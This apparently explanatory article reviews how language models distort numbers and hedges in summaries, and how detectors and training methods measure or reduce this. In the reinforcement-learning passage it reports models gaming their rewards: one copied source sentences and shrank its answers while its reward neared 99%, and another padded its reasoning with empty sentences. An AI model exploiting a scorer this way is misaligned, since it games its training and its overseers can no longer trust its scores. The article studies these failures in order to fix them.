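After learning from text, most chatbots go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer firm answers, this training can make the chatbot strongly favor them, because the firmer answer keeps getting the higher score.

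The main evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). According to the summary by Belem and colleagues, it compared how models at different stages of training answered questions, and found that they began to favor phrases of certainty after preference training. The human preference data and the scoring models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* also found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

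The study did not test rewriting, though, and a model could learn to sound sure of its own answers to questions without becoming worse at reporting a source's uncertainty. When rewriting findings as news, GPT-5.4 also weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, which is not what a general push toward confidence would produce. A more direct test would be to give the same rewriting task to a model before and after preference training.

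### Too few words

Shortening the sentence from the invented migraine trial to "The drug prevented 3 migraine days" cuts it from 40 words to six, but loses the group, the dose, the median, the period, the placebo comparison and the confidence interval. A 200-word summary could hold only five results in full, with no room for anything else. It has to leave something out, and qualifiers are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them.

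The need to shorten must account for some of the losses, but a short text doesn't have to overstate its source. The expert digests that Peters and Chin-Yee used were also condensed versions of medical papers, and they did not broaden conclusions significantly. Extra room doesn't solve the problem either, since Belem and colleagues found inflated certainty even in rewrites about as long as the original. A writer with limited space can also choose qualifiers that take little room, since "may" adds one word and changing "reduces" to "reduced" adds none.

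### Which causes fit which errors

Fabricated numbers have the clearest explanations. XSum's mismatched pairs of articles and summaries trained models to guess. When a model's memory conflicts with its source, it can also produce a number found in neither, as the answer of 1977 in *ClashEval* shows. Models might also garble a number because they represent it poorly internally, but White's experiments don't link poor representation to actual mistakes. All of this evidence comes from models that are now obsolete.

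Misattributed numbers are harder to explain, although they were the most common type of error in the financial summaries and probably in the research agents' papers. The model copied the digits correctly, so its representation of the value was good enough. A shortage of words would explain a missing label better than a wrong one. Prior knowledge can supply the wrong label, as it may have done with Cohen's kappa, but it can't explain why an agent credits its own method with the baseline's score. The football questions come closest to testing for this error, because the model has to match each value to the right player or club across several tables. But they test whether the model uses stored facts instead of the table's, not whether it mixes up two rows. A better test would swap the labels of two results in a source, leave the numbers unchanged, and count how often the summary follows the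 swap.

Models may drop qualifiers and hedges because they lack space, because they imitate human genres, or because of preference training. If lack of space were the main cause, most of the losses would disappear in rewrites of equal length, but they don't. If models imitate human genres, the losses should vary with the kind of writing, and they do, although the paraphrases of scientific findings are an awkward exception. If preference training is responsible, the losses should increase after that stage, but the question-answering study could not show such an increase. Imitation therefore has the most support so far, partly because the evidence on preference training is so thin.

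## How well can software detect a distorted quantity?

A checker only has to detect that a restatement disagrees with its source, not determine why the model distorted the quantity. Which disagreements it can detect depends on how much of the sentence it takes into account.

A source modelled on the 2022 survey of AI researchers might give a median answer of 5% and report that 48% of respondents answered 10% or more. A summary that reads "the median answer was 5%" would be faithful to this source, but one that reads "5% of respondents expect it" would not.

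### Matching numbers

A presence check passes both summaries because 5% appears in the source. In the research agents' papers, such a check accepted about nine in ten unsupported numbers for the same reason. Katwe and colleagues propose a more refined method, the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI), which is one of the three parts of their metric CHI. The other two cover names and the relations between them.

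QHI starts by extracting the numbers from the source, the model's output and a reference summary written by a person. It stores each number with the nearest noun phrase or name, so that it can tell a $4.2 billion acquisition from $4.2 billion in revenue. It then looks for numbers that the texts share, and two numbers match if any of these rules applies:

- **Exact:** they are the same once written the same way, such as 2,500 and 2.5K.
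- **Tolerance:** they are within 5% of each other.
- **Derived:** one follows from the source's numbers by arithmetic.
- **Temporal:** they refer to the same date, such as "last Tuesday" and the date itself.

Let *I*, *R* and *G* be how many numbers the source, reference and output contain, and let *IR*, *IG*, *RG* and *IRG* be how many those texts share. In the survey example, the source has three numbers (5%, 10% and 48%), and the reference and the output each have only 5%. QHI calculates five factors:

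| Factor | What it is meant to capture | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractiveness (QEF) | Numbers in all three texts | 3*IRG* / (*I* + *R* + *G*) | 0.6 |
| Positive hallucination (QPH) | Numbers in the reference and output but not the source | 2*RG* / (*R* + *G*) | 1 |
| Over-focus (QOF) | Source numbers in the output that the reference left out | 2*IG* / (*I* + *G*) | 0.5 |
| Negative hallucination (QNH) | Output numbers found in neither other text | (*G* − *RG* − *IG* + *IRG*) / *G* | 0 |
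| Lost focus (QLF) | Reference numbers that the output left out | (*R* − *IR* + *IRG*) / (*R* + *G*) | 0.5 |

The first two factors raise the score and the others lower it. Let *A* combine the first two and *B* the other three:

$$A = e^{QEF} + e^{QPH} \approx 1.82 + 2.72 = 4.54$$

$$B = e^{QOF} + e^{QNH} + e^{QLF} \approx 1.65 + 1 + 1.65 = 4.30$$

The score is the share of the total that comes from *A*:

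$$\text{QHI} = \frac{A}{A + B} \approx \frac{4.54}{8.84} \approx 0.51$$

Both summaries score 0.51 because 5% is the only number in each. QHI stores the words beside the number but uses them only to choose between several matches, and here there is one. An invented 7% would score 0.30, so the index separates a fabricated number from a copied one.

The formulas also don't match their descriptions. Lost focus should be 0 because the output kept the only number in the reference, but the formula gives 0.5. If the output replaces 5% with 7%, it loses that number, yet lost focus falls to 0. Every factor is between 0 and 1, so the QHI can't exceed 2*e* / (2*e* + 3), or about 0.64, but Katwe and colleagues report a QHI of 0.95 in one of their case studies.

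QHI's matching rules miss some serious errors. A p-value of 0.049 is conventionally significant and one of 0.051 is not, but QHI treats them as equal because they are only about 4% apart. It would also accept a change from 48% to 50%, which turns a minority into half. The rule for derived numbers might accept an invented 43%, because 48 minus 5 is 43.

QHI also depends on a reference summary, which someone asking a chatbot to summarize a new document won't have. Without one, the formula gives the copied 5% and the invented 7% nearly the same score (0.35 and 0.30).

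Katwe and colleagues tested CHI on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 expert-rated summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 16 systems, all older than ChatGPT, including BART, Pegasus and T5. The main result is a rank correlation of 0.66 between the systems' average CHI and their average human rating. But that rating combines consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. For consistency alone, which measures faithfulness, the correlation was 0.25 for CHI and 0.07 for QHI. With only 16 systems, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

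QHI's correlation with consistency was 0.08 for individual summaries. It was low partly because 81.6% of the summaries had the top consistency score, which left little variation to predict. However, MiniCheck, an entailment checker, reached 0.38 on the same summaries.

### Entailment checkers

An entailment checker takes in the whole sentence, so in principle it can distinguish a median from a share of people. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small one with 770 million parameters. It takes a document *D* and a sentence *c* and returns a score *M*(*D*, *c*) from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as supported. If there are several documents, the highest score decides:

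$$\text{support}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

Taking the highest score works for a user who only wants to know whether anything supports the sentence. It won't show that a report cites trial B for a result from trial A, unless the user gives the checker trial B alone.

MiniCheck's training examples affect which errors it is likely to detect. To make some of them, the researchers had GPT-4 write two sentences that supported a claim only when combined, then a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence produced a document that no longer supported the claim. They also deleted sentences from real documents. These 14,000 examples mostly train the model to detect missing evidence, but when a summary distorts a number, the source usually gives a different one. Another 21,000 examples from an older entailment dataset do include contradictions.

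MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets with human labels, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and cost $0.24 to run, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. These results cover errors of every kind and don't separately measure how well either model detects distorted quantities.

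There seems to be no published test of MiniCheck on changed quantifiers. The older checker that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 did poorly, treating "some" as nearly all. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reworded summaries without changing their meaning, and MiniCheck's scores barely changed, as they should. But a checker that hardly responded to wording at all would also pass that test. A useful comparison would be to change "some" to "most" and see whether the scores change.

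Long sources are also difficult to check. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a lightweight entailment model missed summaries that differed from faithful ones by a single altered fact, because the software had cut off the source before the relevant passage. Checking each summary sentence against every part of the source worked best but took about 20 times as much computation.

Entailment checkers also can't detect omissions, since they only check what the summary contains. Katwe and colleagues give the example of a bank that reported $42.4 billion in revenue and set aside $1.5 billion for bad loans because it feared a recession. A summary that gives only the revenue and other good news gets a perfect score from MiniCheck.

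### Altered numbers

Large language models can do the same job without special training, and there are direct tests of how well they notice altered numbers. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, started with true claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They altered the number in each claim, gave a model the claim and the evidence, and asked whether the claim was true. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. The table shows how often each model correctly rejected the altered claims:

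| Alteration | GPT-5 (2025 test) | GPT-5.4 Pro (2026 test) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, written in words | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Wrong value after "about" | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Range that excludes the true value | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Random value | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Minus sign added | 33% | 39% | 54% |
| Digits replaced with "#" | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| *Unaltered true claims accepted* | *76%* | *78%* | *75%* |

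The often-quoted overall score of 74% for GPT-5.4 Pro includes the claims with hidden digits. The test scores "false" as the correct answer for these, but a claim with a hidden number is incomplete and not necessarily false. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini both caught about 90% of the claims altered in the first four ways, which resemble real mistakes.

The last row shows a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such a checker, because GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims. Suppose a model gets 5% of its numbers wrong, and GPT-5.4 Pro checks 1,000 of them with these error rates. It would catch 45 of the 50 wrong numbers but also flag about 208 of the 950 correct ones, so only 18% of its warnings would be justified. The false-alarm rate may well be lower for summaries, because the evidence behind a political claim is often harder to interpret than a single source document.

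Legitimate rounding caused further false alarms in the 2025 test. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off accepted 83% of the unaltered true claims, but only 61% after Aarnes and Setty correctly rounded the number and added "about". When they replaced the number with a range that contained it, the model accepted 44%. GPT-5 was much steadier, at 75% and 73%.

Training on altered claims can greatly improve detection but may teach a model the wrong rule. In the 2026 test, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters detected 98% of the alterations after this training. The researchers then tested it on pairs of Wikipedia sentences that differed only in a number, with one supporting a claim and the other refuting it. The trained model classified both sentences correctly in 54% of pairs, down from 84% before the training. For example, it classified $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million".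 It had apparently learned to check whether two values were close, which fails for any claim with a threshold, such as "48% answered at least 10%". Training on both altered claims and sentence pairs raised the score on the pairs to 97%.

The 90% detection rate may not hold for "5% of respondents expect it", which leaves the number unchanged.

### Judges with a checklist

An LLM judge can assess more than whether a single claim is true, but it may miss wrong numbers when asked only for a general score. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors in good answers and checked whether judges lowered their scores. Two models, both now long obsolete, often did not. Claude 3 Opus gave no penalty for 49% of the miscopied numbers and 35% of the wrong units, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none for 34% and 22%.

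One remedy is to ask about each kind of error explicitly. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions about the faithfulness of a summary, six on each of five themes. Two are about whether the summary's figures differ from or contradict the source's. The six on certainty cover, among other things, whether the summary drops hedges such as "may" and whether its probabilities and frequencies (for example, "likely", "possible" and "certain") match the source's.

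The judge answers every question with a score from 1 to 10. The software averages the scores within each of five themes, and a small neural network trained on human labels turns those averages into a verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight languages averaged 74.9%, ranging from 64.7% in Amharic to 85.5% in Spanish. The same model averaged 70.1% when it gave a verdict directly. On answers based on retrieved passages, for which the researchers used a separate set of questions, the method raised balanced accuracy from 76.7% to 81.6%.

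These figures are for the overall verdict, and Sheth and colleagues don't report how well the questions about numbers or frequencies work on their own. Averaging can also hide a low score. If a summary changes "possible" to "likely", and the judge gives it 2 for frequencies and 10 for the other five questions about certainty, the average is still 8.7. Someone mainly interested in quantities would do better to read the individual answers. For certainty, another option is to show the judge both texts side by side, as Belem and colleagues did.

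The checklist might also miss the median swap. "5% of respondents expect it" uses the same figure as the source, so a judge could truthfully answer that the numbers match. The judge might still flag the error under a broader question, such as whether the summary distorts key details, but the checklist has no question about what each number measures.

### Summaries on which detectors disagree

A detector's accuracy also depends on which summaries it is tested on. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose difficult ones for *FaithBench*. They picked 75 articles because popular detectors had often disagreed about summaries of them. Experts then labelled summaries of each article by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most detectors were right only about 50% of the time.

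The poor result is partly due to selecting summaries on which the detectors disagree. If two detectors call a summary faithful and two others call it unfaithful, two of the four must be wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary is 50%. An earlier version of *FaithBench* (2024) warns that the rankings don't carry over to ordinary summaries. The benchmark shows that the detectors fail on different summaries, but it can't measure how often they fail in everyday use.

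Detection accuracy on the same summaries can vary considerably with the checker and how it is used. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's leaderboard, had a balanced accuracy of 52.6% when it judged whole summaries and 66.7% when it judged them claim by claim. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best LLM judge without examples, reached 68.8%. The same model reached 84.0% with FaithJudge, which gives it human labels for the article's other nine summaries, but this method only works for articles that people have already annotated.

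The 84.0% also leaves out 151 of the 750 summaries, which most annotators had called "questionable" or "benign" instead of clearly faithful or unfaithful. The paper gives FaithJudge's verdicts on these too. If we include them and, like Bao and colleagues, count the questionable summaries as unfaithful and the benign ones as faithful, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy falls to about 78%.

### When the human labels are wrong

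Accuracy figures like these assume that the human labels are right. On most benchmarks, a summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether the labels follow this rule. If *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the labels of a summary's sentences, with 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful, the strict label is the minimum:

$$Y = \min(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

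A summary with one wrong sentence out of three therefore gets 0. An annotator who judges by overall impression might instead respond to the average, 0.67, and call the summary faithful.

Zhang and colleagues had five open models label every sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether human labels correlated more strongly with the minimum or the average of those labels. The average did better for all five models on HaluEval and a set they call AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum.

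Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models' own mistakes could have produced this pattern, because a single false alarm changes the minimum completely and the average only a little. They calculated how many mistakes it would take to undermine the result, compared a sample of the models' labels with a person's, and found that all five models were accurate enough for the result to hold. HaluEval is still weak evidence about annotators, because it treats the reference summaries published with news stories as faithful, and some of those contain stray website text.

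AggreFact-Other is more worrying, because it comes from the same collection of datasets that gave MiniCheck its 74.7%. It contains the collection's multi-sentence examples, except those based on CNN and Daily Mail stories. In 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, all five models flagged at least one sentence. A reviewer examined 28 of the flagged sentences and agreed that 22 were unfaithful. If that proportion holds for whole summaries, about 30% of the "faithful" labels are wrong. The share of flagged summaries was 2% to 14% on the other three benchmarks.

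If label errors were random, they would make good detectors look worse than they are. For a detector that is right with probability *a*, and labels that are wrong with probability *e*, the measured accuracy would be

$$a' = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

A detector that is right 95% of the time would score only 86% against labels with 10% errors.

Averaging bias is systematic, so it can make a benchmark rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose annotators label 100 summaries faithful and 100 unfaithful, but 30 of the "faithful" ones contain a wrong sentence. A perfect detector flags those 30 and so agrees with the labels on 170 of the 200 summaries, or 85%. A lenient detector that overlooks the same 30 errors can agree on all 200. The benchmark would then rank the lenient detector first because it misses isolated errors, such as a single wrong number in an otherwise accurate summary.

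A difference of a few points between two detectors' scores therefore means little unless someone has checked the labels sentence by sentence. Tests with planted errors are less prone to wrong labels because the researchers know which number they changed.

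## Which methods reduce the distortion?

A checker that detects wrong numbers can also help prevent them, for instance by choosing the best of several drafts, as HERMAN did in 2020. Later methods change how a model is trained, steer it while it writes, organise the evidence beforehand, or check the numbers when software displays them.

### Choosing between drafts

Zhao and colleagues designed HERMAN for summarization models that produce several candidate summaries and normally output the most probable one. HERMAN reranks the candidates by whether the article supports their quantities.

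The researchers needed summaries with wrong quantities to train HERMAN, so they made them from XSum. Software found the quantities in each human-written summary, including dates, percentages, sums of money and counts. The researchers labelled the original summary "verified" and made an "unverified" version by replacing its quantities with others of the same type from the article, so a date could only be replaced by another date. They also labelled each quantity, and HERMAN learned to predict the labels for both the summary and its quantities.

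HERMAN labelled 80% of the summaries correctly on new pairs made in the same way, but a flaw in the data made the task easier and may account for part of this accuracy. The false quantities all came from the article, while most of the true ones did not, because at most about 29% of XSum summaries with quantities repeat one from the article. If the test pairs were typical, a rule that called any number found in the article false would have been right about 85% of the time. HERMAN can't have learned only this backwards rule, since in some published examples it preferred a number from the article to one that wasn't there.

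The main test used ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the human version, and recall is the share of the human version's words that appear in the summary. With BART, the strongest of three summarization models, HERMAN raised precision from 41.5 to 43.5 but lowered recall from 49.6 to 47.9. F1, which combines the two, rose only from 44.6 to 44.8. Always picking the shortest candidate gave higher precision (47.0) and F1 (45.4) than HERMAN, though those summaries contained fewer quantities. ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness here because many quantities in the human summaries don't appear in the articles.

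Three volunteers also compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the model's original choice in 7. On the other 18, the majority preferred HERMAN's choice in nine and the original in nine. Coin flips would favour HERMAN in 12 or more of the 19 unanimous pairs about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

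HERMAN adds little computation because it selects from summaries the summarization model already produces, but it can't help when all of them are wrong. In one article, a tax on insurance was set to rise from 6% to 9.5%. The original summary said premiums would rise "by 9%", and HERMAN selected one that said they would rise "by 9.5%". All three volunteers considered this more faithful, although the tax was rising by 3.5 percentage points. In another case, a girl killed in a crash was three years old, and HERMAN replaced a summary that gave her age correctly with one that gave it as six.

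### Training on marked errors

Fine-tuning, or further training, can make a summarization model less likely to write a wrong number. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small open models summarize news articles and chat conversations, then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each summary that disagreed with the source. This produced 111,897 training examples, 47,678 of which had at least one marked error.

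The researchers compared three ways of using these examples. All three give the faithful summaries a weight of 1 − ε and the unfaithful ones a weight of ε. Two of them act directly on the marked tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *H* is the set of marked tokens and *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to token *x*, gradient ascent and unlikelihood training minimize these losses:

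$$L_{\text{ascent}} = \epsilon \sum_{x \in H} \log p(x) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\epsilon \sum_{x \in H} \log\bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)$$

Both losses fall as the wrong token becomes less probable, but they behave differently once it is already rare:

| Probability of the wrong token | Gradient ascent loss | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 0.11 |
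| 1% | −4.61 | 0.01 |

The table leaves out the weight ε. Unlikelihood training gives almost no reward for lowering the probability further once it falls below 10%. Gradient ascent rewards further reductions without limit, which probably explains why it worked only with a tiny weight of 0.01. With larger weights, it could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text.

The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It records how each copy's parameters changed (τ), then adds the first change to the original parameters θ and subtracts the second:

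$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + (1 - \epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{faithful}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\text{unfaithful}}$$

The comparison model learned only from the faithful summaries. On chat conversations, GPT-4o scored the models' consistency with the source out of 5:

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
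| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Because GPT-4o both marked the training errors and scored the results, the models may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o scores highly. Scores from AlignScore, a separate automatic checker, also improved with all three methods, which reduces this concern. Scores on a third metric, BARTScore, mostly fell, but BARTScore rewards probable wording, and the training deliberately made some words less probable. The study did not check GPT-4o's markings against human ones or compare its methods with preference training.

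Almost all the extra work happens before the model is used, since the trained model writes summaries at its normal speed. The method also suits quantities in principle, because a summary may get one number wrong and everything else right. But the results cover errors of all kinds, not just those in quantities. Omissions are particularly difficult because there may be no wrong word for GPT-4o to mark, for example when a summary leaves out "among adults who completed the trial".

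### Training on preferences and rewards

Preference training may have taught chatbots to sound firm, but it can also teach them to be faithful. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example pairs a better summary *y*⁺ of a source *x* with a worse one, *y*⁻. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

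Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a summary, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the better summary's probability relative to the worse one's.

Several papers use DPO to improve general faithfulness. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) chooses preference pairs by combining several automatic scores. *TrueBrief* (2026), which works with small models, pairs each better summary with several worse ones. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) uses a claim verifier to choose pairs of patient summaries and controls for how much the summaries cover. It compares DPO with writing eight summaries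 and keeping the one that the verifier rates best. This second method resembles HERMAN, but it requires eight drafts and eight checks every time, whereas a model trained with DPO writes only one draft.

Training a model on pairs of summaries that differ only in "6" and "9", or in "may reduce" and "reduces", would teach it the distinctions that matter for quantitative claims. Summaries ranked by an overall faithfulness score can differ in many ways at once, so they show the model much less clearly what made one better.

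In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions from sources and rewarded for sentences that the sources supported. The checker rarely rejected copied sentences, so the model copied more. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for giving the exact expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6, even as the reward reached 98.9%. Penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour limited the damage, with answers of 60 words and a score of 41.8. The paper's remedy is to reward each sentence only if the source supports it and the model didn't copy it.

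Scoring each sentence for faithfulness isn't enough on its own. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) used HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's leaderboard, to give each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 or −1 for faithfulness. The model began to write sentences that were correct but added no information, and these had to be penalized too. In summaries, the same scoring would probably encourage a model to leave numbers out.

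*MERIT* (2026) comes closer to rewarding exact quantities, although its models answer questions about tables instead of summarizing. A correct answer earns 1 point, and correct evidence, calculation and format can each earn up to 0.5. The model must cite table cells by position and value, and every number in its calculation must come from a cited cell or an earlier step. Software then runs the calculation and compares the result with a verified result. For example, to report a $14.1 million rise in income, a model must cite the cells for both years and subtract one from the other. A similar reward for summaries would need a list of correct cells for every number a summary might include, and that list would be much harder to prepare than the answer to a single question.

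### Checking a summary as the model writes it

An ordinary entailment checker judges complete sentences, so it can catch a wrong number only after the model has written it. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a checker with about 1 billion parameters to judge unfinished text. It classifies a fragment as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole text agree with the source.

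At each step, the summarization model proposes a set of likely next tokens. The checker adds each one to the text so far and estimates the probability *p* that the source supports the result. If *p* is below 0.5, the software lowers the token's score ℓ:

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + 5 \log\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Suppose a model summarizing the migraine trial has written "Patients on the drug had a median of" and is choosing between 6 and 9. If the checker gives the version with 9 a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 5 log(0.2/0.8), or about −6.9, which makes 9 about 1,000 times less likely relative to 6. A token that the checker gives a probability of 0.4 becomes only about 8 times less likely, and the software doesn't penalize tokens above 0.5.

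Word order matters because a number can come before the group it describes. If the model starts with "The median was 9", the checker should accept the fragment, because "in the placebo group" could still follow. It then has to stop the model from writing "in the drug group". The software keeps three partial summaries at a time, so the model can sometimes abandon a bad start.

Harary and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 articles each from XSum and the CNN and Daily Mail collection. The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that a larger version of MiniCheck judged to be supported:

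| Llama 3 model | XSum: normal | XSum: guided | CNN/Daily Mail: normal | CNN/Daily Mail: guided | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 2.8 to 2.9 times as long |
| 3B | 76.2% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 1.6 to 1.8 times as long |
| 8B | 81.5% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 90.8% | 1.4 times as long |

With the largest model, guidance removed about 30% of the unsupported sentences on XSum and 24% on CNN/Daily Mail. With the 1B model, it took 5 seconds per XSum summary. An older method, which finishes a temporary summary for every candidate token before checking it, took 114 seconds and improved faithfulness less. Harary and colleagues also report that the guided 3B model, using half the memory, matched the unguided 8B model on XSum but was 2 points behind it on CNN/Daily Mail.

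The guide and the main evaluator are both entailment checkers, so they may miss the same errors. Scores from GPT-4.1 also improved, but for the 8B model on CNN/Daily Mail they rose only from 3.87 to 3.90 out of 5. None of the scores measures quantities separately from other content, though some of the guide's training examples involve quantities, such as a summary that gave New Zealand's 120-member parliament 170 members.

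The guide misses many errors. On naturally occurring mistakes, its F1 score for detecting unsupported fragments was 47.6 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for MiniCheck. Harary and colleagues examined 30 unsupported fragments that the guide had accepted, and attributed a third of these failures to wording that closely resembled the source. A misattributed number is likely to have this problem, since both the number and the words around it come from the source.

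One guided summary published as a success still misstated a number. The article said that the goalkeeper Lenny Pidgeley had made 260 appearances for nine clubs, but the summary said "over 260 league appearances", adding both "over" and "league". It also called him a Leatherhead player, whereas the original summary had said that he played for Forest Green. Harary and colleagues count Forest Green as a hallucination, but the article mentions his possible "Rovers debut", and Forest Green's full name is Forest Green Rovers. The guidance may therefore have replaced a correct inference with an error.

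The method also needs direct access to token scores, so it works with open models but not with most commercial chatbots.

### Linking figures to their explanations

A financial summary can contain a correct number and a correct explanation that don't belong together. In one bank's report, growing loan balances had raised interest income while lower interest rates had reduced the yield. Some automatic summaries blamed the falling yield on loan growth. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, tried to prevent such mistakes by having a model establish the links before writing:

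1. The model extracts short claims from the text and tables, keeping each number's unit, period and place in the source.
2. It links each claim from a table to any text that explains, compares or qualifies it.
3. It merges duplicates, but only if they agree on details such as the measure and period.
4. It plans which claims to include, in what order, and which links to keep.
5. It writes the summary, using a few similar examples as a guide, and lists the supporting claims for each sentence.

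In the bank's table, net interest income was $634.3 million in 2015 and $620.2 million in 2014. According to the text, total revenue had risen by $25.7 million, $14.1 million of it from net interest income and $11.6 million from other income. The second step links the two table entries to the $14.1 million in the text, so the summary can explain where the increase came from.

Zhou and colleagues measure the result with a score called Table-Grounded Faithfulness (TGF). A model splits the summary into claims, and an LLM judge, o3-mini, rates each relevant aspect from 1 to 5:

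- **Numeric grounding (*N*)** is whether the source supports the number with the right measure, unit, group and period.
- **Analysis support (*A*)** is whether the source supports the trend or explanation.
- **Relation consistency (*R*)** is whether the source links that number to that explanation.

The judge rates each claim three times, and the software converts every rating *r* to (*r* − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, before averaging the three. The score *F* for a claim depends on what it contains:

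$$F = \begin{cases} N & \text{if it only gives a quantity} \\ A & \text{if it only gives an analysis} \\ \min(N, A, R) & \text{if it links the two} \end{cases}$$

The TGF of a summary is the average *F* of its claims. Suppose a summary correctly reports that income rose by $14.1 million and that card fees were higher, but wrongly presents the fees as the cause. If *N* and *A* are both 1 and *R* is 0.25, the claim scores 0.25. Averaging the three would give 0.75 and largely hide the error. Averaging across claims can still hide it, because a summary with this claim and nine perfect ones scores 0.925.

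The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings of the same aspects at 0.63 for relations, 0.52 for numbers and 0.31 for analysis. They matched the human ratings better than two general faithfulness checkers did, especially on relations.

Using GPT-5-nano, LOOMSUM had the highest TGF on two large sets of company reports. However, adding its parts one at a time shows that the gain over simpler methods is small:

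| Method | TGF, cash and debt | TGF, revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document given to the model | 69.3 | 68.2 |
| Retrieved passages and table rows | 76.3 | 69.5 |
| Separate claims only | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| Claims with links | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| Claims with links and a plan | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Full LOOMSUM, with example summaries | 79.4 | 71.4 |

Splitting the document into claims made the summaries much less faithful than giving the model the whole document. Linking and planning recovered most of the lost faithfulness, and adding example summaries put LOOMSUM ahead of the other methods. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same examples to the retrieval method, LOOMSUM's advantage shrank to 2.0 points on one set and 1.0 on the other. LOOMSUM's summaries of revenue and profit were also more than twice as long as the retrieval method's, which may have helped it include more explanations.

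LOOMSUM costs about 1.5 cents per long report but takes around two minutes. Calculating TGF costs up to 35 cents per summary. On shorter Chinese reports, a much older program that copies sentences got a higher TGF than LOOMSUM (66.4 against 63.7), though it covered less of what the human summaries contained. Copying a sentence safely keeps a number with its label if both are in that sentence.

*FinNextAssist* (2026) describes a financial system that checks whether component figures add up to reported totals. It sends failures back for up to two rounds of revision and marks anything it still can't verify as unsupported. The addition check would catch a single altered component, but not two swapped ones. In the bank's report, swapping the $14.1 million and $11.6 million figures leaves the total at $25.7 million.

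### Numbers that carry their source

The methods so far make errors less likely without guaranteeing anything about a particular number. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a narrow guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's reliability. It works with structured data, such as a World Bank database, in four steps:

1. A search tool returns records, each with an identifier, a measure, a country or other subject, a date, a value and a unit.
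2. The model writes its answer and puts each number in a tag with the identifier of the record it came from.
3. The display software looks up the record and compares its value with the tagged number under a stated rule.
4. The software marks the number as verified if it matches and warns the reader if it doesn't. A number without a tag gets no mark.

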